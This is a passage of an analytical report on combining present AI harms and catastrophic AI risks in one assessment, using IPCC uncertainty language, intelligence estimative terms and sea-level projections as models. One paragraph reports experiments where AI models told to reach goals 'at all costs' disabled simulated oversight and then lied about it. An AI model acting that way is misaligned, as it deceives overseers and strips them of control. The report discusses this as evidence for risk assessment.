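# Reporting present harms and catastrophic risks in one AI risk assessment

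## What a combined AI risk assessment has to report

In an AI risk assessment, experts describe the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause or could cause, and judge how good the evidence for each one is. Some of these harms already occur. Criminals clone a relative's voice to obtain a bank transfer, and schoolchildren use "nudify" apps to turn photographs of classmates into pornography. Others have never occurred, such as a pandemic started by someone who got laboratory advice from a chatbot, or a loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Governments have to divide limited money and attention among all of these, so they need some way to compare them. Climate scientists have faced a similar problem since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first report in 1990, because they have to cover measured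 warming and possible abrupt changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, in the same report.

### Scientific assessments and the IPCC

A scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts judge the state of the evidence on a question for governments. The experts mostly weigh existing studies rather than do new research, and they leave policy decisions to others. A committee of the US National Academies, which compared eight assessment efforts on subjects such as ozone, climate and biodiversity, emphasized that assessment is a process in which experts deliberate over what is known in response to what users need to know. The committee said this deliberation can affect decisions as much as the printed report does. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, use a looser definition that includes any formal effort to assemble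 "selected knowledge" publicly for decision makers, and for AI that means someone has to choose which harms to include. Because an assessment's effect on a decision is very hard to trace, the National Academies committee looked instead for credibility (other experts find the work technically sound), legitimacy (people with a stake in it find it fair) and salience (it addresses what users have to decide, when they have to decide it). An assessment can have one of these qualities and lack another. For example, a report with forty pages on loss of control and two on sexual deepfakes might satisfy computer scientists but look illegitimate to people who campaign for deepfake victims.

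The IPCC is probably the best-known body that produces such assessments. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and it has 195 members, according to its factsheet (IPCC, 2024). It does no research, runs no models and takes no measurements, according to a companion factsheet (IPCC, 2024). Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess the published literature, and thousands more review their drafts. Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of warming and adaptation to them, and ways to limit it. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) describes a cycle of reports that takes five to seven years, in which each working group's report comes with a short summary that governments approve line by line. For comparison, ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. The reports discuss the effects of different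 policies but do not recommend any. They use calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary in which each word for likelihood or confidence has a stated meaning.

### A harm people can count and a catastrophe they cannot

A present harm is damage that AI is already causing and that someone can at least partly count. Sexual deepfakes, which are AI-generated intimate images of real people, are an example. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2%, or roughly 350 respondents, said that someone had made such images of them without consent. If the sample were random, chance alone would shift the figure by only about a quarter of a percentage point either way. Larger errors arise because victims may not know that the images exist or may not want to tell a pollster.

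Incident databases have a different weakness because they record only what gets reported. The OECD's database shows a steep rise since 2021 in monthly reports of incidents involving AI-generated content. That could reflect more harm, more journalists covering the subject, or both. Such databases also miss cases because embarrassment keeps individuals and institutions from reporting fraud.

Courts are slower, but they can force disclosure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study of how the state should govern the most capable AI models, recounts how tobacco companies publicly stressed uncertainty about the harm of smoking even though their own research had confirmed it. Robust evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, but the lawsuits that exposed the companies' internal evidence were not settled until 1998. Court files already contain evidence of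 AI's effects too, including legal briefs that cite nonexistent precedents.

A tail risk is an outcome that would cause extreme damage and whose probability experts consider low or do not know. There have been no AI-assisted pandemics, so assessors have to use evidence other than past incidents to assess that risk.

Some of the evidence comes from laboratory tests. In one study, OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Uplift studies measure the danger a little more directly. Researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do a task. Studying the real task could break weapons laws or treaties, so researchers often substitute a harmless one, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Bengio and colleagues report that early uplift studies found little or no effect, while a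 more recent one found that AI helped substantially. These results are hard to interpret because the early studies had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, and they became outdated quickly as models improved. A would-be attacker also still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials, which no test of a model's knowledge measures.

Assessors also use causal arguments, which describe how a catastrophe could happen. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) describes causal chains for six risks but doesn't assign them probabilities. In the biological case, the hazard is a model with weapons-relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Mapping the steps in between helps show where someone could intervene.

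An argument of this sort can sometimes be strong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. That prediction, however, rests on physics whose parts experimenters had already tested. In the argument about loss of control, the parts are still disputed: whether AI systems will become capable enough to undermine human control, whether they will tend to use that ability, and whether people will deploy them where they have the chance. In some experiments, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But researchers set up the conditions that encouraged this behaviour, so the results are little guide to how often it would occur elsewhere.

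The remaining evidence is expert opinion, and experts disagree widely about loss of control. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would detect the problem in time.

A risk can also move from one group to the other. The California study, drawing on the first *International AI Safety Report* from January 2025, grouped AI-enabled hacking with biological attacks and loss of control as risks with unclear but growing evidence. A year later, Bengio and colleagues listed cybersecurity among the risks with robust empirical evidence. An assessment therefore needs rules that still work when a risk is reclassified.

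### Risk, likelihood and confidence

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Some disciplines multiply the two. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* notes that the IPCC's concept is broader, treating known probabilities and consequences as a special case and also covering risks whose probabilities or consequences are imprecise, contested or unknown.

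Likelihood is the probability that an outcome occurs, given as a number or as a word tied to a range. Confidence is a judgement of how well founded a finding is, based on the evidence and on how far experts agree. Assessors need to report both because a low likelihood can come with high or low confidence. The chance of winning a lottery is tiny, and anyone with the rules can work it out exactly, so the likelihood is low and the confidence high. An expert who puts the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic next year at one in 10,000 also gives a low likelihood, but with hardly any confidence, and a colleague could defend a figure a thousand times smaller. Low confidence means that the estimate could be badly wrong in either direction, though readers easily take it to mean that the outcome is unlikely.

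Deep uncertainty is a state in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. The definitions from the IPCC and in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the US research organisation RAND, also include disagreement over how to value the possible outcomes. An AI-assisted pandemic involves all three problems. Experts disagree about the model, since some think attackers are held back by missing knowledge and others point to materials and practical skill. Nobody has an observed frequency from which to estimate a probability. There is no agreed way to weigh a small chance of a pandemic against a large number of frauds.

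### What an unmeasurable number does to a ranking

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI catastrophe would kill a billion people, and that another harm is known to kill 1,000 people a year. If the chance of the catastrophe is one in 10,000 each year, the expected number of deaths is 1,000,000,000 × 1/10,000, or 100,000 a year, which is a hundred times the toll of the other harm. If the chance is one in 10 million, the expected number is 100 a year, a tenth of that toll. The two tolls are equal when the chance is one in a million.

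| Yearly chance of a billion deaths | Expected deaths a year | Chance of 30 years without the event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 99.997% |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 99.9997% |

As the last column shows, thirty uneventful years are almost certain on every row, so living through them gives almost no reason to prefer one row to another. Rejecting an annual probability of one in 10,000 at the usual 95% standard, by waiting alone, would take about 30,000 uneventful years, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself 30,000 times is about 0.05. Better statistics on the counted harm would not help either, because even with an exact count of those 1,000 deaths, the ranking would still depend on a probability that nobody can measure.

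In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at almost every cognitive task) is not meaningful, because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes them as part of a wider camp that wants hard evidence before strong regulation. The lack of data is hard to dispute, but without an estimate, a ranking of risks by expected deaths has to leave the catastrophe out. This has the same effect on the ranking as assigning the catastrophe a probability of zero, which no data support either.

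Expected deaths is a debatable measure of risk. At an annual probability of one in 10,000, the catastrophe kills nobody in almost every year, and a government could reasonably give it more weight, or less, than 100,000 certain deaths a year. The measure also leaves out most of the harm done by sexual deepfakes, because most of that harm is not death. Climate assessors faced the same problem. In its 2001 report, the IPCC sorted the main climate risks into five categories, including extreme weather, the distribution of impacts and large-scale singular events, and did not combine them into one total.

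### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers who act early on AI have to rely on limited evidence, but if they wait for more, they may act too late. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the evidence dilemma. Some early AI rules, for example, apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers, which a threshold on training does not capture. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the early internet to illustrate the danger of waiting. Researchers had described its security weaknesses well before 1988, when a graduate student's self-copying program compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. By the time commercial users arrived, the insecure design was largely locked in.

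The dilemma is worse for tail risks. Waiting a year to act on a present harm lets the harm continue but also provides a year's data, whereas waiting on a catastrophe that has not happened may provide very little. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches before its loss in 1986 contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Even if 28% of launches failed, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of nine successes in a row, so the record was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

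They argue more broadly that a high bar for evidence systematically favours harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. They add that industries have delayed regulation by demanding more evidence, and their main examples are tobacco and fossil fuels. The tobacco case fits present harms better than tail risks, because the evidence existed and the companies disputed it. Fossil fuels are a closer match for tail risks, because the energy companies' internal simulations predicted damage that had not yet occurred.

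On the other side, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued more narrowly, in a passage Casper and colleagues also quote, that the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard if the policy is "highly committal". This narrows the disagreement considerably. Casper and colleagues mainly want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, and the California study likewise favours incident reporting, company disclosure and access for outside researchers. Such rules would probably improve the count of deepfakes and frauds fairly soon. For a pandemic, they could provide test results and records of near misses, but not a frequency.

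### Three possible designs

Assessors could rank every risk on one common scale by estimating its probability and severity. This would give governments the comparison they need, but the ranking can reverse when one expert changes a guess by a factor of ten, and a precise-looking number can make it hard to see how weak its basis is.

Assessors could instead write one report with different rules for different kinds of evidence. Entries on present harms would rely on counts and surveys, with their known gaps. Each tail risk would get a causal account, the relevant test results and a statement of confidence, with a probability only where experts can defend one. This suits the evidence better, but it gives readers no common scale for comparing present harms with tail risks, so they may judge importance by the number of pages each gets.

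Assessors could instead write separate reports on present harms and catastrophic risks. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* moves partly in this direction. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, omits subjects that the 2025 edition covered, such as bias and privacy, and is meant to complement a new UN scientific panel on AI. Separate teams can each use methods that fit their material, and they don't have to compete for space. But no one is then responsible for comparing the two lists, and a risk that moves from one category to the other, as hacking did, could end up in both reports or in neither.

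This report tests these designs against four cases from climate assessment and four from AI. It begins with the separate scales that the IPCC developed for likelihood and confidence.

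## The IPCC's scales for likelihood and confidence

In 2000, 2005 and 2010, the IPCC issued guidance on how its authors should express likelihood and confidence. Half a century earlier, intelligence analysts had trouble with words for likelihood.

### Sherman Kent's table of odds

In March 1951 US intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". As Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the head of the State Department's planning staff then asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, a cofounder of the CIA's Office of National Estimates, had in mind about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the State Department official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him, and found that they had taken the phrase to mean probabilities ranging from 20% to 80%.

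Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a table that tied words to odds. They first tried eleven phrases but abandoned that version because neither the evidence nor the words could support such fine distinctions. Their second version had five bands between certainty and impossibility. "Almost certain" meant 93% (±6 points), "probable" meant 75% (±12), "chances about even" meant 50% (±10), "probably not" meant 30% (±10), and "almost certainly not" meant 7% (±5). The bands leave gaps, such as 12% to 20%, and none covers a chance of one in a thousand.

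Kent wanted analysts to keep the word "possible" for important events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to add an adjective such as "serious" or "distinct". Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the scheme gave language false precision, and he never got the table adopted as a standard glossary. A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

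### Three working groups, three habits

IPCC authors had no common vocabulary for uncertainty in their first two reports. For the 2001 report, Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote a guidance paper with seven steps, which *Agreeing to disagree* (Swart, Bernstein and colleagues, 2008) reproduces. Authors were to identify the most important uncertainties, document the ranges in the literature, decide how much precision the science allowed, and describe the distribution of possible values, including improbable outcomes with large consequences. They were then to rate the state of knowledge in standard terms and write a "traceable account" of how they had reached their estimate. They could also use formal methods to elicit expert judgement.

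Most authors concentrated on the standard terms. Swart and colleagues, who had taken part in IPCC assessments, thought this was partly because authors are volunteers with other jobs and little time, and a scale in a table is much easier to apply than a seven-step procedure. Working Group I, which covers the physical science, developed its own likelihood scale. Working Group II, which covers impacts and adaptation, mostly used levels of confidence. Working Group III, which covers ways to limit warming, largely ignored the guidance.

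For the 2007 report, the IPCC (2005) offered authors three sets of terms in its *Guidance Notes for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fourth Assessment Report*. One described the amount of evidence and the level of agreement. The other two, for confidence and likelihood, were defined with numbers. "Very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct, "high confidence" about 8 in 10, "medium" about 5 in 10, "low" about 2 in 10 and "very low" less than 1 in 10. On the likelihood scale, "very likely" meant a probability above 90%. Confidence was meant to describe whether a model, an analysis or a statement was correct, and likelihood whether an outcome would occur. But a statement that an outcome will occur is correct exactly when the outcome occurs, so for such statements the two scales measure the same thing.

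The working groups continued to express uncertainty in different ways. Working Group I mostly used likelihood, Working Group II combined likelihood with confidence, and Working Group III used only the terms for evidence and agreement, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010). Swart and colleagues thought such differences were legitimate. Physical scientists have long series of measurements, whereas future emissions depend on what people decide to do, and assigning a probability to those decisions can imply knowledge that nobody has. AI assessors also have to consider both measurements and human decisions. They can measure a model's score on a virology test repeatedly, but they can't use the score to predict what an attacker will decide.

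### High confidence on thin evidence

*Climate Change Assessments* (InterAcademy Council, 2010), a review of the IPCC's procedures by an organisation of national science academies, criticised how Working Group II had used the confidence scale in its 2007 summary. The group had given high confidence to the much-quoted finding that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020", although the finding came from a small number of unpublished studies. The reviewers added that "up to" arguably made the sentence certain to be true, since a small loss would fit it as well as a large one.

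They found the same weakness elsewhere among the 71 conclusions about future impacts. Many didn't specify a period or a climate scenario. One conclusion, given very high confidence, was that nearly all European regions would suffer from some future impacts of climate change. This may well be true, but it would be hard to refute with any evidence. Authors who are free to choose the wording can reach almost any level of confidence by making the claim vaguer. A sentence such as "AI could cause serious harm in the coming years (very high confidence)" would have the same fault.

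The reviewers also could not tell whose judgements the ratings reflected or how the authors had reached them. They recommended that every working group rate evidence and agreement, explain its ratings, and use probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence. They also wanted the reports to give numbers alongside the likelihood words and to use formal expert elicitation where practical.

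### The 2010 guidance note

The IPCC rewrote its rules within months. In the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) kept the likelihood scale but removed the numbers from the confidence scale. The likelihood terms are these:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
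| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely", and their boundaries are deliberately "fuzzy". Authors must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a narrower range or a full probability distribution to any of these terms when authors know enough to give one.

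Confidence has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. Authors arrive at a level by rating the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and agreement as low, medium or high. The combination determines what they may report:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **High agreement** | Confidence or likelihood, if possible | Confidence or likelihood, if possible | Confidence or likelihood |
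| **Medium agreement** | Confidence, if possible | Confidence, if possible | Confidence or likelihood, if possible |
| **Low agreement** | Evidence and agreement terms only | Confidence, if possible | Confidence or likelihood, if possible |

Confidence rises towards the top right of the grid, but no formula converts a cell into a confidence level. Two teams could rate a finding "medium evidence, high agreement" and still give it different levels of confidence, so each team must publish a traceable account of its reasoning in the chapter. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn against reading confidence as a probability.

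They also set out six situations, from least to most knowledge about a quantity:

- If the processes behind it are poorly known or nobody can measure them, authors give only the evidence and agreement terms and explain what governs the outcome.
- If they know the direction of change but not its size, they give a level of confidence where they can.
- The same applies if they know the size only to an order of magnitude.
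- If they can give a range, they attach a likelihood to it where possible, and otherwise a level of confidence.
- If they can determine a probability for an event, they state a likelihood, and their confidence should be high or very high.
- If they can determine a whole probability distribution, they present it, including its tails as far as possible. Here too confidence should be high or very high.

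In the last two cases, authors need not state their confidence. A reader who sees "very likely" without a confidence level is supposed to infer that confidence is at least high. In practice, authors sometimes give a probability with lower confidence, and then they must state the level beside it.

When authors meet to settle on a rating, they tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and they anchor on figures from earlier reports. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down a personal estimate before the discussion starts. Doing so might have exposed the disagreement on Kent's board before the Yugoslavia estimate went out.

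### One finding taken through the steps

The finding that human activity caused most of the recent warming shows how the rules work. In 1996 Working Group I wrote only that the "balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". By 2007 it could write that most of the warming since the mid-20th century was "very likely" due to the increase in greenhouse gases.

Under the 2010 rules, a team would first make the claim specific enough to be proven wrong. The 2007 sentence is fairly specific: it names a quantity (global average temperature), a period, a cause and a share, with "most" meaning more than half. Next the team would rate the evidence. The evidence is robust because temperature records, basic physics and climate models separately support the same conclusion. Agreement among scientists is also high, which puts the finding in the top right corner of the grid,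 where confidence is high or very high. Because researchers can compare the observed warming with what models produce from different causes, the team can also determine a probability, so it reports a likelihood and leaves the confidence unstated. In 2013 Working Group I called it "extremely likely" that human influence had been the dominant cause of the warming.

For an earlier version of this judgement, in the 2001 report, the authors started from an estimate, based on observations and models, that the chance of a significant human signal in the climate was above 90%, or "very likely". They then lowered it to "likely", above 66%, because they did not fully trust the models. Swart and colleagues describe this as a mixture of two kinds of probability, and note that the report did not explain it. It became known only when a researcher studied how the authors had written the report. Readers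 in 2001 therefore could not tell whether "likely" was the calculated probability or a higher one that the authors had reduced because of doubts about their models.

The 2010 rules only partly prevent this. Doubts about a model should reduce confidence, because they concern the quality of the evidence. But Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors who state a likelihood to estimate the role of "structural uncertainties", which include errors in the models. The same doubt can therefore lower the likelihood, the confidence, or both.

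### How the two scales relate

The philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill discuss this problem in *Climate Change Assessments: Confidence, Probability, and Decision* (2017). The IPCC's 2013 report found, with medium confidence, that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere. The confidence here applies to a probability judgement, that the chance is at least 66%. Other findings have a level of confidence but no likelihood, so the confidence applies directly to a claim about the world. It is then hard to say how "high confidence" that something will happen differs from calling it "likely", except that the IPCC has declined to give a number. It is also unclear what a government should do differently if confidence is medium rather than high. *An Evaluation of the treatment of risk and uncertainties in the IPCC reports*,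 by Renn and a co-author, also found the conceptual basis of the guidance inadequate.

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill propose that confidence should always apply to probability judgements, and that IPCC authors could make several such judgements about the same quantity. The same evidence can support a vaguer claim with more confidence than a precise one. Formally, each level of confidence corresponds to a set of probability distributions, and the set for a higher level contains the set for a lower one. Decision makers then choose a level according to the stakes. They can rely on the narrow range for a minor decision, but should use a wider range in which they have high confidence when a mistake would be disastrous.

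Suppose, again with invented figures, that experts have medium confidence that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe killing a billion people lies between one in a million and one in 10,000. They have high confidence only that it lies between one in 100 million and one in 100. The medium-confidence range gives between 1,000 and 100,000 expected deaths a year, so the catastrophe ranks at least as high as a harm known to kill 1,000 people a year. The high-confidence range gives between 10 and 10 million, so the catastrophe could rank above or below that harm. Under the proposal, decision makers can see at what level of confidence the ranking stops being reliable. They still need a rule for choosing within the wide range, such as preparing for the worst probability in it, and that choice depends on how cautious they want to be. The proposal also means more work for the experts, who may find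 it hard to give even one defensible range.

US intelligence agencies have a simpler rule. In Intelligence Community Directive 203, the Director of National Intelligence forbids analysts to combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst can write that an attack is unlikely this year and then, in a separate sentence, that confidence in this judgement is low because the information is fragmentary. High confidence means that the information is good or that the question allows a solid judgement, though the judgement may still be wrong. The rule doesn't settle the philosophical question, but it makes "low confidence" harder to mistake for "unlikely", and the second sentence gives analysts room to explain their confidence level. The IPCC puts "(medium confidence)" at the end of a sentence, which is more compact, and journalists are less likely to drop the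 label when they quote the finding.

The same likelihood words also have different official meanings in different fields. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) lists these meanings. "Very likely" means 80–95% for US intelligence and 75–85% for Britain's Defence Intelligence, compared with 90–100% for the IPCC. A 40% chance is "unlikely" in the US scheme and "about as likely as not" in the IPCC's. AI assessments have readers in both security agencies and science ministries, so an assessment that uses one of these vocabularies without printing the numbers will mislead some of them.

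### How readers understand the words

Psychologists have tested whether people read the likelihood words as the IPCC intends. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. Each read 13 sentences taken from the 2007 report, some of them altered, and gave a best estimate of the probability the authors intended, along with the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with it. One group got no help, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside each term in the sentence, either the IPCC's range or a narrower one.

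| Term | IPCC meaning in 2007 | Median reading, words only | Median reading, words with numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

The words-only column combines the group with no help and the group with access to the table. These readers' estimates lean towards 50%, and the median reader took "very unlikely" to mean the same as "unlikely". Putting numbers in the sentence cut the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%. The separate table helped much less. Averaged over the four terms, 13.5% of the people who could open it gave a range wholly within the IPCC's definition, compared with 6.1% of those with no help.

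Awkward sentences could have caused some of the misreading. To get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely", the researchers rewrote four sentences, and three became double negatives, such as one about heat waves that were very unlikely not to become more frequent. All three "unlikely" sentences had been rewritten, so that row deserves some caution. But two of the three "very unlikely" sentences kept their original wording, and Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. Attitudes to climate change did not consistently explain the readings either.

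Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found the same result abroad in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, a similar survey with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. It produced almost 11,000 valid responses, according to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, a summary that Budescu (2016) wrote for the IPCC. Some participants read eight sentences as printed, with the table available, while others read them with the numerical range after each term. Fordham University reported that most of those who saw only words took "very likely" to mean around 70%. With numbers in the sentence, the share of estimates within the IPCC's range rose from about 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from about 19% to 37% for "very likely". About two-thirds of the estimates were still outside the range printed beside the term.

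Translation may add to the problem. *Lost in translation?* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more from the IPCC's definitions and varied more from person to person.

Another remedy would be to change the definitions to fit ordinary usage. Ho and colleagues asked Americans what the four words meant to them, derived new ranges from the answers, and tested them against British and Australian participants' interpretations. Between 41% and 50% of estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 25–27% for the IPCC's. Part of this gain arises because one version of the new scale starts "very likely" at 75%, and a range 25 points wide includes more answers than one 10 points wide. The wider range would also make the term less precise. Authors who had established a probability above 90% would be using a word that could mean 75%,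 unless they also printed the number. Budescu recommends both changes, with categories that no longer overlap, a numerical range beside every term, and permission for authors to narrow the range when the evidence allows it.

IPCC authors were divided over the 2014 results. Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting for the news site SciDev.Net, quote Shreekant Gupta, a coordinating lead author, who thought the IPCC should consider the results carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who had helped draft a summary for policymakers, saw no need for change, because officials from 195 countries had understood the current terms and raised no serious objection. The experiments did test members of the public rather than officials, but a lack of objections is weak evidence of understanding. Kent's colleagues had not objected to "serious possibility" either, though they took it to mean different odds.

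In a report that covers both present harms and tail risks, readings that drift towards 50% can make the two seem closer in probability than they are. By the IPCC's definitions, something "very likely" is at least nine times as probable as something "very unlikely". In the 2009 experiment, the median readings of these terms without numbers were 86% and 33%, a ratio of less than three. If AI assessors called continued deepfake abuse very likely and some catastrophe very unlikely, many readers would underestimate how much more probable the assessors thought the abuse was.

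### What authors report, and what they leave out

Since 2010 IPCC authors have relied heavily on the confidence scale. Scott Janzwood (2020) studied reports written under the new guidance and found that confidence ratings were broadly adopted across chapters and reports, according to a summary in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth collected 8,094 sentences with such ratings from the three volumes of the IPCC's latest assessment to test whether language models could guess the expert rating. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, a commentary on the 2014 report on impacts, noted that probability terms did not appear very often, while terms for evidence, agreement and confidence were more frequent. Herrando-Pérez (2019) counted the uncertainty terms in IPCC reporting and judged the language conservative.

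Far fewer findings appear at the bottom of the scale. Lacombe and colleagues say that authors largely exclude findings with very low confidence from the final reports, for lack of evidence. Their collection cannot show how many findings this affects, because they searched only for the other four levels and published reports don't record findings that were dropped earlier. The practice follows from the guidance, in which Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to present findings with low or very low confidence only in "areas of major concern" and to explain carefully why they are doing so. Governments then approve the summary line by line, so authors have to justify a sentence based on weak evidence several times.

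A catastrophic risk would usually count as a major concern, and Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage authors to describe the tails of distributions because improbable outcomes can have large and irreversible effects. But their other rules work against this. If assessors judge that evidence on an AI-assisted pandemic is limited and agreement low, they may report only those two ratings, without a level of confidence or a likelihood. For sexual deepfakes, they can cite a large survey and give a percentage. Both entries follow the rules, but an official can quote a number only from the deepfake entry. Authors can also publish a range that covers only the processes they understand, as Working Group I did with sea level in 2007, and readers may not notice what it omits.

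The procedure a group uses to reach an estimate can also lower the probability it gives to extreme outcomes. The InterAcademy Council cited studies in which informal discussion aimed at consensus produced distributions with less weight in the tails than formal elicitation did. If one author thinks a disaster has a 5% chance and everyone else in the group says 0.1%, the agreed figure will probably be closer to 0.1%.

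Even where assessors can defend a probability, the likelihood words are too coarse for rare events. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 1%. That range includes yearly chances of one in 10,000 and one in 10 million, a difference that reversed the ranking in the earlier example of a catastrophe that kills a billion people. Neither of Budescu's experiments tested how people read "exceptionally unlikely". For tail risks, assessors would need to give numbers or add words that distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million.

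The limits on low-confidence findings are justified because, without them, authors can publish alarming claims on almost no evidence, and such claims can spread widely, as the African yield figure did. However, the guidance uses the strength of the evidence to decide both whether authors may give a probability and whether a finding should appear in the summary. Weak evidence is a good reason to withhold a probability, but a much poorer reason to leave out an outcome that would kill millions of people. The decision to mention such an outcome could depend instead on how bad it would be and whether there is a credible way for it to happen. The IPCC moved some way towards this when it later began to report low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes as a separate category.

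Kent's "possible", without any adjective, was an early attempt at such an entry. He meant it to alert readers to an important event so that they could make contingency plans, without implying that analysts knew the odds. He warned that it would stop working if analysts used it for too many minor matters.

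## Sea-level rise: how fast ice loss was left out of the 2007 IPCC range

In February 2007 the IPCC's Working Group I projected that global sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s. The range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because no accepted model of it existed. The IPCC noted the exclusion beside the figures, yet many news articles reported that the threat had shrunk. The IPCC needed three more reports to find a way to present the sea-level rise that faster ice flow could cause.

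Ice sheets lose ice by melting at the surface and by flowing outward and breaking off into the ocean. Scientists can calculate surface melting fairly well from temperature and snowfall, but the flow can change quickly. Floating ice shelves hold back the glaciers behind them, and when a large section of the Larsen B shelf in Antarctica disintegrated in early 2002, those glaciers sped up. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) pointed out that the ice-sheet models of the time did not capture how shelves collapse or how they hold glaciers back. It estimated that the West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres, though even the fastest conceivable collapse would take centuries.

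### How the authors built the range

Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer who attended the approval meeting in Paris with the German delegation, broke the range down by source on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2007). For the scenario with the highest emissions, the best estimates were 28 cm from the expansion of warming seawater and 12 cm from glaciers outside the two ice sheets. Surface changes on the ice sheets subtracted 3 cm, because in the models Antarctica gained more from snowfall than Greenland lost to melting. Ice flow added 3 cm, so the ice sheets' net contribution to the 40 cm total was zero.

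For its published range, the IPCC (2007) assumed that the recent acceleration in ice flow would keep adding to sea level at a constant rate. In the full chapter on projections, it estimated that rate at about 0.32 mm a year, based on 1993 to 2003, which comes to 3.5 cm over 110 years. It also worked out two alternatives, which it left out of the range. If the acceleration was temporary and died away, the projected rise would fall by 2 cm. If ice loss grew in proportion to warming, the top of the range would go up by 10 to 20 cm. The IPCC had no model linking warming to ice flow, so the proportion was a guess, and it stressed that it could not assess the likelihood of any of the three cases.

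The 2007 IPCC report gave no likelihood for its sea-level range as a whole. The range covered the middle 90% of model results, which does not mean the real rise had a 90% chance of falling inside it. The report also acknowledged that the known contributions added up to 0.7 mm a year less than the observed rise of 1.8 mm a year since 1961, and that its projections might therefore be too low.

### Where the caveat stood

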